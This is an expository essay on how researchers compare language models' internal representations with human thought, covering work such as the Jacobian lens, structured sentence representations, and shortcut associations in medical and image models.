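Researchers could also disrupt how people and the model solve the problems. Remembering a string of digits while answering takes up people's working memory, and should cause more errors on problems that require holding an intermediate result. If ablating the part of a model that appears to hold the same result causes the same wrong answers on the same problems, copying from human text becomes a much less likely explanation for the match, because the model's training text doesn't describe the effects of removing one of its attention heads.

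## Comparing internal organisation with human thought

Making the same mistakes is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person and a model to have similar internal organisation. Their organisation could be similar in several ways. Both might keep a few things available for deliberate use while most of their processing runs without them. Researchers might be able to predict brain activity from a model's activations, and vice versa. Or both might build their thoughts out of reusable parts, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that minds must. None of these similarities requires the same algorithm. For example, Claude and a person adding 36 and 59 could both hold an intermediate total where later steps can use it, even if they reach that total in different ways.

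### Words a model is ready to say

Someone riding a bicycle can plan dinner and describe the plan, but cannot describe how they keep their balance. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory to explain this difference. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work separately. Information becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read.

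Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models. They started from the fact that people can usually put the contents of their workspace into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Strengthening the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, immediately or later in the text.

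A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position alters the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. A table of slopes, called a Jacobian, gives the size of each effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over many positions in a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_n}$$

In each of the $N$ tables, $x_n$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and one position in a prompt, and $y_n$ is the final layer's residual stream at the same position or a later one. To read the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, they multiply them by $J_\ell$ and then apply the steps that normally turn the final layer's activations into token probabilities:

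$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the activations, $W_U$ converts them into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities rank every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the top few.

The averaging matters because an activation can have an unusual effect in one prompt. Suppose that strengthening a certain pattern by one unit raises the logit of "spider" by 0.8 in each of four prompts. In one of them, which is about legs, it also raises the logit of "eight" by 2, and in the other three it has no effect on "eight". If the lens used only the prompt about legs, it would rank "eight" first. The average increases over all four prompts are 0.8 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", so the lens ranks "spider" first, which reflects what the pattern generally disposes the model to say.

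An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the final layer. It gives similar results in the last few layers but often produces meaningless fragments in earlier ones.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens included "nine" in some of the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In the final layers, the next piece of "crookedly" ranked at the top instead.

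A topic appeared in the ranking more often when the models were told to ignore it than when it was never mentioned, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. This similarity may come from the mention of the topic rather than a failed effort to suppress it, because simply mentioning a topic could have almost as much effect as asking a model to think about it.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

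A ranked list of words shows what an activation tends to make the model say, but not whether the model uses it on a particular prompt. To test this, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the rankings for the middle layers although the prompt doesn't contain the word. The researchers measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two values, and left the rest of the activations alone:

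$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $c$ holds the two values, and $\sigma$ swaps those values. If the values are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". After the swap, Claude answered 6.

The second step worked with a new input, as it did when Texas was swapped for California. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, replacing the intermediate step with another from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

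Swapping the animals, the intermediate step, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal before computing the answer. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it partly overlapped with the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than other representations of the same intermediate step. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same step to get a representation of it that didn't depend on the lens. They split this into a combination of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it produced the matching answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value.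 The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by changing the lens part in later layers.

In global workspace theory, many processes can read the same item. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this holds in a language model by replacing its internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" during prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China each time. But across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or represent them in a form that no single-word direction captures. The second explanation is plausible because other language models represent numbers as helices.

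### What the model can do without them

If the similarity to people goes further, routine processing should continue when these representations change. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced its representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it read the question that came with each passage. Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

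This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Spanish passage was still in the prompt. Attention heads could take Spanish words and grammar directly from it, whatever the researchers did to the word "Spanish" in the question.

A test on line lengths avoids most of this problem because it changed the activations at every position. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared among the lens's top tokens, and swapping the representations of numbers in the forties for those in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. So the model could use line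 length in two ways, only one of which went through the representations that the lens finds.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They left out of the removal any token among the model's ten most likely next words, to avoid blocking the output directly. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero. It had little effect on answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because the written steps held information that the activations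 would otherwise have held.

The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. That division doesn't match the human one well, since many people can answer a trivia question instantly but have to think hard about a multiple-choice exam. The tasks the model could still do well mostly involve choosing or copying an answer, while most of those it did worse on require it to produce its own words. Since the lens finds words that a model is ready to produce, removing them might damage free writing regardless of how much reasoning it requires. Testing the same questions with and without answer options would separate the two explanations.

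Gurnee and colleagues concede that their division matches the human one only partly, and that they can't predict which tasks will need these representations. If "automatic" means "unaffected by the ablation", the finding that automatic tasks survive is true by definition. The line-length experiment is more convincing because the underlying information stays the same and only its use changes.

The lens's designers point out other limits. The lens has directions only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its rankings make no sense to people. It shows little in the first third of the network, which could be a fact about the model or a failure of the lens. The designers also don't know what causes a representation to enter the workspace.

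### Where the workspace comparison fails

Stanislas Dehaene, who studied the man who could no longer add 2 and 2, also helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the Anthropic study, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark. They are not neutral, because the finding supports their theory and they exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team during the study, which makes the differences they list more telling.

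In people, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off a sudden, widespread burst of activity after about a quarter of a second, called ignition. A slightly weaker stimulus produces only local activity that soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache had objected that nobody had shown this all-or-nothing pattern in Claude, and the Anthropic team added an experiment. They blended the input for two country names and put the blend at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled close to one country or the other.

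This resembles ignition, but a sharp choice between two countries could also happen in a network with no shared workspace. A stricter test would check whether one item keeps another out of the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude's performance on an arithmetic task got worse, though only moderately, when it also had to hold a concept in mind.

Claude and people also differ in capacity. People can hold three or four separate items in working memory, whereas about 25 lens directions are active in Claude at once, though many of these are related, so the number of separate ideas is smaller. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were present after it had read only the first few. Claude seems to have been representing the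 category, so counting words overstates how many things it holds.

A brain also keeps information active through loops between its regions. A transformer passes each token through its layers once, and can extend its computation only by writing more tokens. But its attention heads can retrieve activations from far back in the text, while a person's working memory fades within seconds. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, since conversations don't change its weights.

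The human workspace is thought to depend on specialised neurons with long connections, whereas Claude's consists of directions spread over ordinary neurons. That difference is at Marr's implementation level and may not affect what either system can do, but the differences in memory probably do. A person who loses track halfway through a long calculation may have forgotten an early digit. A model that makes the same mistake can still look the digit up, so its failure needs another explanation, such as retrieving the wrong position.

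None of this settles whether Claude is conscious, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

### Predicting brains from models, and models from brains

The comparison with a workspace relies on a theory of the brain, but researchers can also compare a model's activations directly with brain recordings. They usually show the same pictures or sentences to the model and the subjects, then fit a formula that uses the model's activations to predict the activity of each recorded neuron or each small region in a brain scan. If the formula also predicts activity for new pictures or sentences, the model contains information that resembles what the brain represents.

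A model can predict brain activity well and still represent a great deal that the brain doesn't. Suppose one unit in an image network responds to how round an object is and another to the grain of the photograph, while a neuron responds only to roundness. The network predicts the neuron's response perfectly, but the neuron predicts only the roundness unit. Someone who tested only how well the network predicts the neuron would call the match perfect.

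Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested the other direction, which they call reverse predictivity, in a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, to predict the units of image-recognition networks. Networks that predicted the monkeys' neurons well still had many units that the neurons could not predict. When the researchers predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, accuracy differed much less between the two directions.

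Electrodes record only a small sample of neurons, so a unit might be hard to predict just because the matching neurons weren't recorded. That problem would also affect predictions between monkeys, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The study concerns vision, though, and doesn't show how large the mismatch would be for language models.

Even a good match in both directions would not show that two systems use the information in the same way, because they can represent the same properties of a picture and base their decisions on different ones. The effects of damage give more direct evidence about which information a system uses. Researchers at the University of South Carolina have compared language models with disabled parts to people who have language problems after a stroke, using the same kinds of language test, and they report similarities in the errors.

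Any system that stores related words close together can be expected to show some similarities to human thought. A patient with brain damage and a damaged model may both call a fork a spoon only because they share this feature. The comparison would be more informative if damage to one part of the model mainly caused errors of meaning, damage to another mainly caused errors of sound, and the two patterns matched those of patients with damage in different places. Even then, the corresponding parts of the model and the brain might handle the same kind of information but process it differently.

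### Who helped whom

A brain scan or a list of active words may show that "doctor", "lawyer" and "helped" are all present without showing who helped whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their own lens has this problem, since it identifies concepts but doesn't show how the model combines them. Fodor and Pylyshyn made combination central to their case against connectionism. Language models have since learned to handle sentences, logic and computer code very well, but this doesn't settle whether they use structured representations to do so.

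Thomas McCoy, who led the HANS study of word overlap, returned to this question with three colleagues, including Paul Smolensky, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with the problem that if a network represents a sentence by adding together a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same total.

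Smolensky had proposed a solution in 1990. His tensor product representations treat a sentence as a set of fillers, such as "cats", in roles, such as subject. The network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a table, and adds up the tables for all the pairs. Leaving out the verb for simplicity, let "cats" be (1, 0), "dogs" (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). The two sentences then become

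$$\text{cats chase dogs: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{dogs chase cats: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a table by the subject vector recovers the subject. The first table gives (1, 0), the vector for "cats", and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for "dogs". With less tidy vectors, the tables would look like random numbers, but the same multiplication could still recover the words.

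Nobody designs ordinary networks to do this, so McCoy and colleagues tested whether they learn to. They fitted a formula of the form

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to a network's internal representations, where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for each filler and its role, $\otimes$ is the multiplication just described, and $W$ and $b$ convert the result to the network's own format. They then replaced the network's representation with the formula's output and let the rest of the network continue. If it still gave the right answer, the formula had captured what the later parts needed.

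The researchers developed the method on small networks that reverse lists of letters, then applied it to seven language models with similar success. They studied GPT-OSS-20B most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. Using the formula reduced performance by at most 2.36%, in arithmetic, according to The Insider's Russian news report *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*.

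The researchers could also edit the structure. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The Insider gives an average success rate of 90% for such edits.

A network might instead have learned a separate vector for every combination, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object". To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without sentences that had "scientist" as the subject. The formula still worked when they added such sentences. The network therefore seems to combine words with roles consistently, which is the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks don't guarantee.

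The finding supports the idea that networks can learn something close to a symbolic system without being built as one. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still count this as implementing a language of thought. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares models to pointillist paintings, which are only dots close up but show a pattern from further away. The resemblance to symbols is only approximate. In one case, The Insider reports, a program that reconstructed sentences from GPT-OSS's representations was 71% accurate on the actual representations and 96% accurate on the formula's cleaner versions of them.

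The formula is also much less flexible than the mappings that can make any network match any algorithm, so its success is stronger evidence. But it describes how the model represents its input, not what the model does with it. A prompt consists of separate words in a fixed order, so a transformer that only kept each word together with its position would fit a similar formula. In "the lawyer was helped by the doctor", the first noun names the person being helped, whereas in the active version it would name the helper. Comparing formulas based on position with formulas based on meaning, over active and passive sentences, would show which the model's later layers rely on.

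According to The Insider, McCoy and colleagues accept that people may represent sentences in a similar way, but they warn that only studies of brain activity could establish this.

### Many mechanisms at once

Structured representations can coexist with a messy set of methods for using them. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms with little central control, and compare it to a large committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. When Claude completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, one pathway promotes sports in general because of the words "plays" and "sport", another promotes basketball because of the name, and their combined effect produces the answer.

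They also describe a more systematic test by Jack Merullo and his colleagues, who separated weights that affect a model's predictions on many inputs from weights that affect only a few. Removing the specialised weights made the model worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. One model can therefore contain both general procedures and a large store of particular cases.

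A good mechanism doesn't always determine the answer. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it. The models are less likely to accept a valid argument with odd premises about apples and "institutions" than one of the same form about apples and fruit. McCoy and colleagues' formula could accurately describe how a model represents both arguments, with every word in its proper role, and the model could still judge them by how plausible they sound.

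Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also take shortcuts and process information in parallel. Global workspace theory even assumes many separate processors. The difference, in their view, is that people can override their shortcuts and try to explain many facts with a few principles. This is their main reason for trusting human understanding more.

They are somewhat unfair to models, because they compare the ideals of human science with what models do on ordinary prompts. Most people fail Wason's card task and never notice that they applied the wrong test. Physics shows that people can search for general principles, often over years and with a lot of help from each other, but not that a person answering a single question is using such a principle.

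There is also some evidence that models can override a habit. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the country, but it made Claude wrongly say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different one. Claude apparently needed an explicit representation of the obvious answer to avoid giving it.

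Avoiding a word on request is much easier than noticing that a plausible conclusion doesn't follow. Syllogisms would make a better test, because researchers already know how people handle them with less time to think. In 2005 Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found that people who had to answer within ten seconds relied more on whether the conclusion was believable. If models override their shortcuts in a similar way, suppressing the representations found with the Jacobian lens should make them accept more invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject more valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. If it only made them worse at every kind of syllogism, the likeness to deliberate human reasoning would be much weaker.

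## Deciding what to do with an association people do not use

Models use some associations that have no counterpart in human reasoning. Such an association may be a fault that harms people when someone acts on it, a real regularity that is easy to disturb, or a discovery that people could learn from.

To decide what to do with an association people do not use, researchers can check whether it still holds in data from another source, such as a different hospital. They can ask whether it would still hold after an intervention, since acting on a prediction often changes the conditions that made it true. They can also test whether people who learn the association get better at the task.

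### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average.

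The rule was true of the records, and would probably be true at any hospital that treated asthmatics the same way. It stops being true when a hospital uses it to decide whom to treat. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records predicts 5%, so the hospital sends them home, and 25 in every 100 die instead of 5. In Pearl's notation, the model has learned the first of these quantities and the doctor needs the second:

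$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) \qquad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\ do(\text{treat at home}))$$

More records of the same kind would not help, because they contain few asthmatics whom doctors sent home.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. On one set of data, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. The researchers still rejected the networks. The networks had presumably learned the asthma rule too, and the researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the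 risk of death.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up a separate score for each of 46 facts about a patient, and for ten pairs of facts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, and each $f$ is a curve or a heat map that a doctor can look at. A very high fever, for instance, adds a point or more, and each point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

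The asthma pattern appeared again in the graphs, which also showed a lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, get earlier and more aggressive care. The jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 are harder to judge. The first may occur because retirement changes people's health insurance, and the second could reflect how doctors treat the very old or could be an error in the model. Each pattern was strange enough to investigate, but explaining it required knowledge of how hospitals work.

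### X-rays that reveal their hospital

Researchers cannot read the rules of an image network this way, so they have to find its faults by testing it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

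At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily do this, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

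The Indiana images also came only from outpatients, and people had labelled them by a different procedure. To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
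|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on familiar hospitals and, generally, the worse they did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. But the gap between the two columns is large in the unbalanced sets and almost disappears in the balanced one, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

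A drop in scores at a new hospital is weaker evidence without such an experiment. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reports that image classifiers did worse on children's X-rays from Hainan than on a public collection from Guangzhou, by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Hainan hospital had confirmed its diagnoses by identifying the pathogen, so a difference in how the X-rays were labeled could explain some of the drop.

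A model can also perform well on data from a new hospital and still be useless. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues point out that a network might learn to detect the tube. It could then score well at many hospitals, but in an emergency department it would miss patients who have not yet been treated.

### Patterns too small to see

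An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the network calls it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the alteration often changes a pattern that people can't see but that does help to tell cats from dogs. Many researchers had treated such errors as malfunctions.

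They define a feature as a function $f$ that gives each image $x$ a number. With two categories, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

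Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 without visibly changing the picture. The feature is useful, with $\rho = 0.3$, but after an attack it averages −0.2 for cats, which wrongly indicates a dog. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using this feature, because it lowers the loss on unaltered pictures.

To test whether such patterns are real, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They chose the false labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labelling every dog a cat and every cat a ship.

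| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, false labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the most convincing, even though its scores are lowest. A network that had learned what people see in those pictures would classify every ordinary dog as a cat and score close to zero. The network tested scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about real cats from pictures of other things.

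The replies limited the claim but didn't refute it. Gabriel Goh found that the alterations also add a little visible information about the false label, which explains a small part of the accuracy with random labels. This information can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible content points to the wrong answer. Goh also showed that a feature can meet the formal definition just by mixing a robust pattern with useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept that this is a gap in the definition but reply that networks trained on such mixtures would not have done well on ordinary pictures. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others. A new network could not learn to classify from them, so some adversarial examples are faults of a particular network.

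People may perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. They did better than chance on most of the images. The cause of adversarial examples is also disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that they arise from overlap between features inside a network. Any alternative explanation has to account for what the new networks learned from the mislabelled pictures.

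These patterns hold for new pictures from the same collection, but pictures from a new source would be a stronger test. The X-ray study is a reason to require that test. The way a hospital compresses its images is also invisible to most people, and it predicted pneumonia only while the hospitals stayed the same.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters can learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many close matches between its representations and human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the system that people lack.

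AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took a continuation it preferred and some it rejected, and searched for a simple direction along which the activations were higher at every step of the preferred one. They treated each direction as a candidate concept. They then took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions where the concept applied. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped about a quarter of the rest because activations from human games could describe them just as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

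In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which later makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen, so the detour is not the waste of time it appears to be.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts and solved 13 of 52. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts and solved 24 of 51. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. They did better on eight of the concepts, worse on two, and the same on three.

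The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight rises, two falls and three ties, all in whole puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it is far less certain than reported.

The study also had no comparison group. The early version of AlphaZero learned less from random AlphaZero positions than from positions that shared a concept, but none of the grandmasters studied random positions. Schut and colleagues accept that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. A "correct" answer was one that matched AlphaZero's, and nobody tested whether the players won more games afterwards. The study is good evidence that experts can learn from AlphaZero's play, but weaker evidence that they learned these 13 concepts.

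Discoveries are also unusually easy to check in chess, because a program that beats everyone can supply the answers. A scientist who takes a hypothesis from a model has to test it by experiment, and the result is more convincing if a separate group finds the same thing using its own data.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example because a description in ordinary chess language would make a new concept sound like an old one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words instead. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so they see understanding a model as partly a communication problem. New words could name machine concepts that people need to learn, or human concepts that people want to teach a machine.

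A useful word must be general enough to use again but specific enough to be informative. For the pneumonia model, one example would be a single word for "a condition that gets a patient treated sooner." It would cover asthma, and perhaps chest pain and chronic lung disease, and a doctor who saw it would know not to accept the low risk without considering the earlier treatment.

Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can control a model precisely. It is less clear that the word helps anyone understand the model, because people can use a control without knowing how it works. A better test would be to teach people a word through examples and see whether they can predict how the model behaves in cases they haven't seen.

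An existing word is sometimes enough to name the association. "V-shape" adequately describes what the cat-and-car neuron detects, though somebody had to notice the shape first. But familiar words can mislead. Bau told Mounk that a model may use English words in its written reasoning with meanings of its own, so a reader can misunderstand the reasoning even when every sentence seems clear.

### What exam scores leave out

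Exams work for people because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. If a doctor reads a hundred X-rays correctly, an examiner can expect the doctor to do about as well on the next hundred at another hospital. The same score from a model supports that expectation only if the model's method also works on the other hospital's X-rays.

Zech and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A doctor who ranked the mixed X-rays that well by looking at lungs would not do so much worse on each hospital's X-rays separately. Anyone who wants to use a model for a job therefore has to test it on that job, under the conditions in which it will be used.

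Unfamiliar reasoning is not a reason to mark a model down either. A chess teacher applying the usual principles would wrongly call AlphaZero's bishop move a mistake. The asthma rule looked just as odd, but it was dangerous. The two differ in what happens when somebody follows the advice, and neither a high score nor a sensible explanation can replace testing that.

### Choosing a remedy

If an association turns out to be a fault, developers can change the data, restrict how people use the model, edit the model or replace it.

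Changing the data worked fairly well for the X-rays. When the data had the same rate of pneumonia for both hospitals, the network's score at the hospitals it was trained on was a good guide to its score in Indiana. But developers can balance the data only for causes they know about. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones every time, and the inpatients had more pneumonia. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers realised only after looking through the images.

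The ideal data on asthma would come from sending some asthmatics home at random, which would be unethical. Retraining without asthmatics leaves the model with no evidence about them. Caruana and colleagues also mention recording every asthmatic as a death, but this treats receiving care as equivalent to dying.

For fragile patterns, developers can use adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst alterations an attacker could make, so that patterns an attacker can reverse no longer lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues instead removed such patterns from the training pictures, and ordinary training then produced a more robust network. Either method can reduce accuracy, because it discards information that helps with unaltered pictures. Giving up some accuracy makes sense for a system that people have a reason to deceive, or one whose decisions must be explainable in terms people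 understand, but it may not be worthwhile for a machine that sorts parts in a closed factory.

Restricting a faulty model to certain uses can make it correct. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment. Even for insurers, its predictions will fail if hospitals stop sending asthmatics to intensive care. Restricting the X-ray model to one hospital would not have solved its problem, because departments within the hospital differed.

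An association is simple to edit when the model gives each fact its own score. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma score to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. A score of zero treats a patient with asthma as an average patient, which still underestimates the risk. Redrawing is better, but the expert has to supply a number that the records don't contain. The model also scores wheezing and chronic lung disease, and those scores may carry some of the same misleading information. A neural network is harder to edit because a developer first has to find every part that uses the association, and backup parts can restore it.

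Replacing the model makes sense when developers can't tell how many other faults it has. In the 1990s, that meant accepting a less accurate model. By 2015, that loss of accuracy had almost disappeared for this kind of data. Caruana and colleagues' readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that is hard to interpret. An X-ray gives a model thousands of pixels instead of 46 named facts, and a doctor would learn very little from a separate graph for each pixel. A readable model for X-rays would need to first identify signs a radiologist can check, such as fluid around the lungs, and base its diagnosis only on those.
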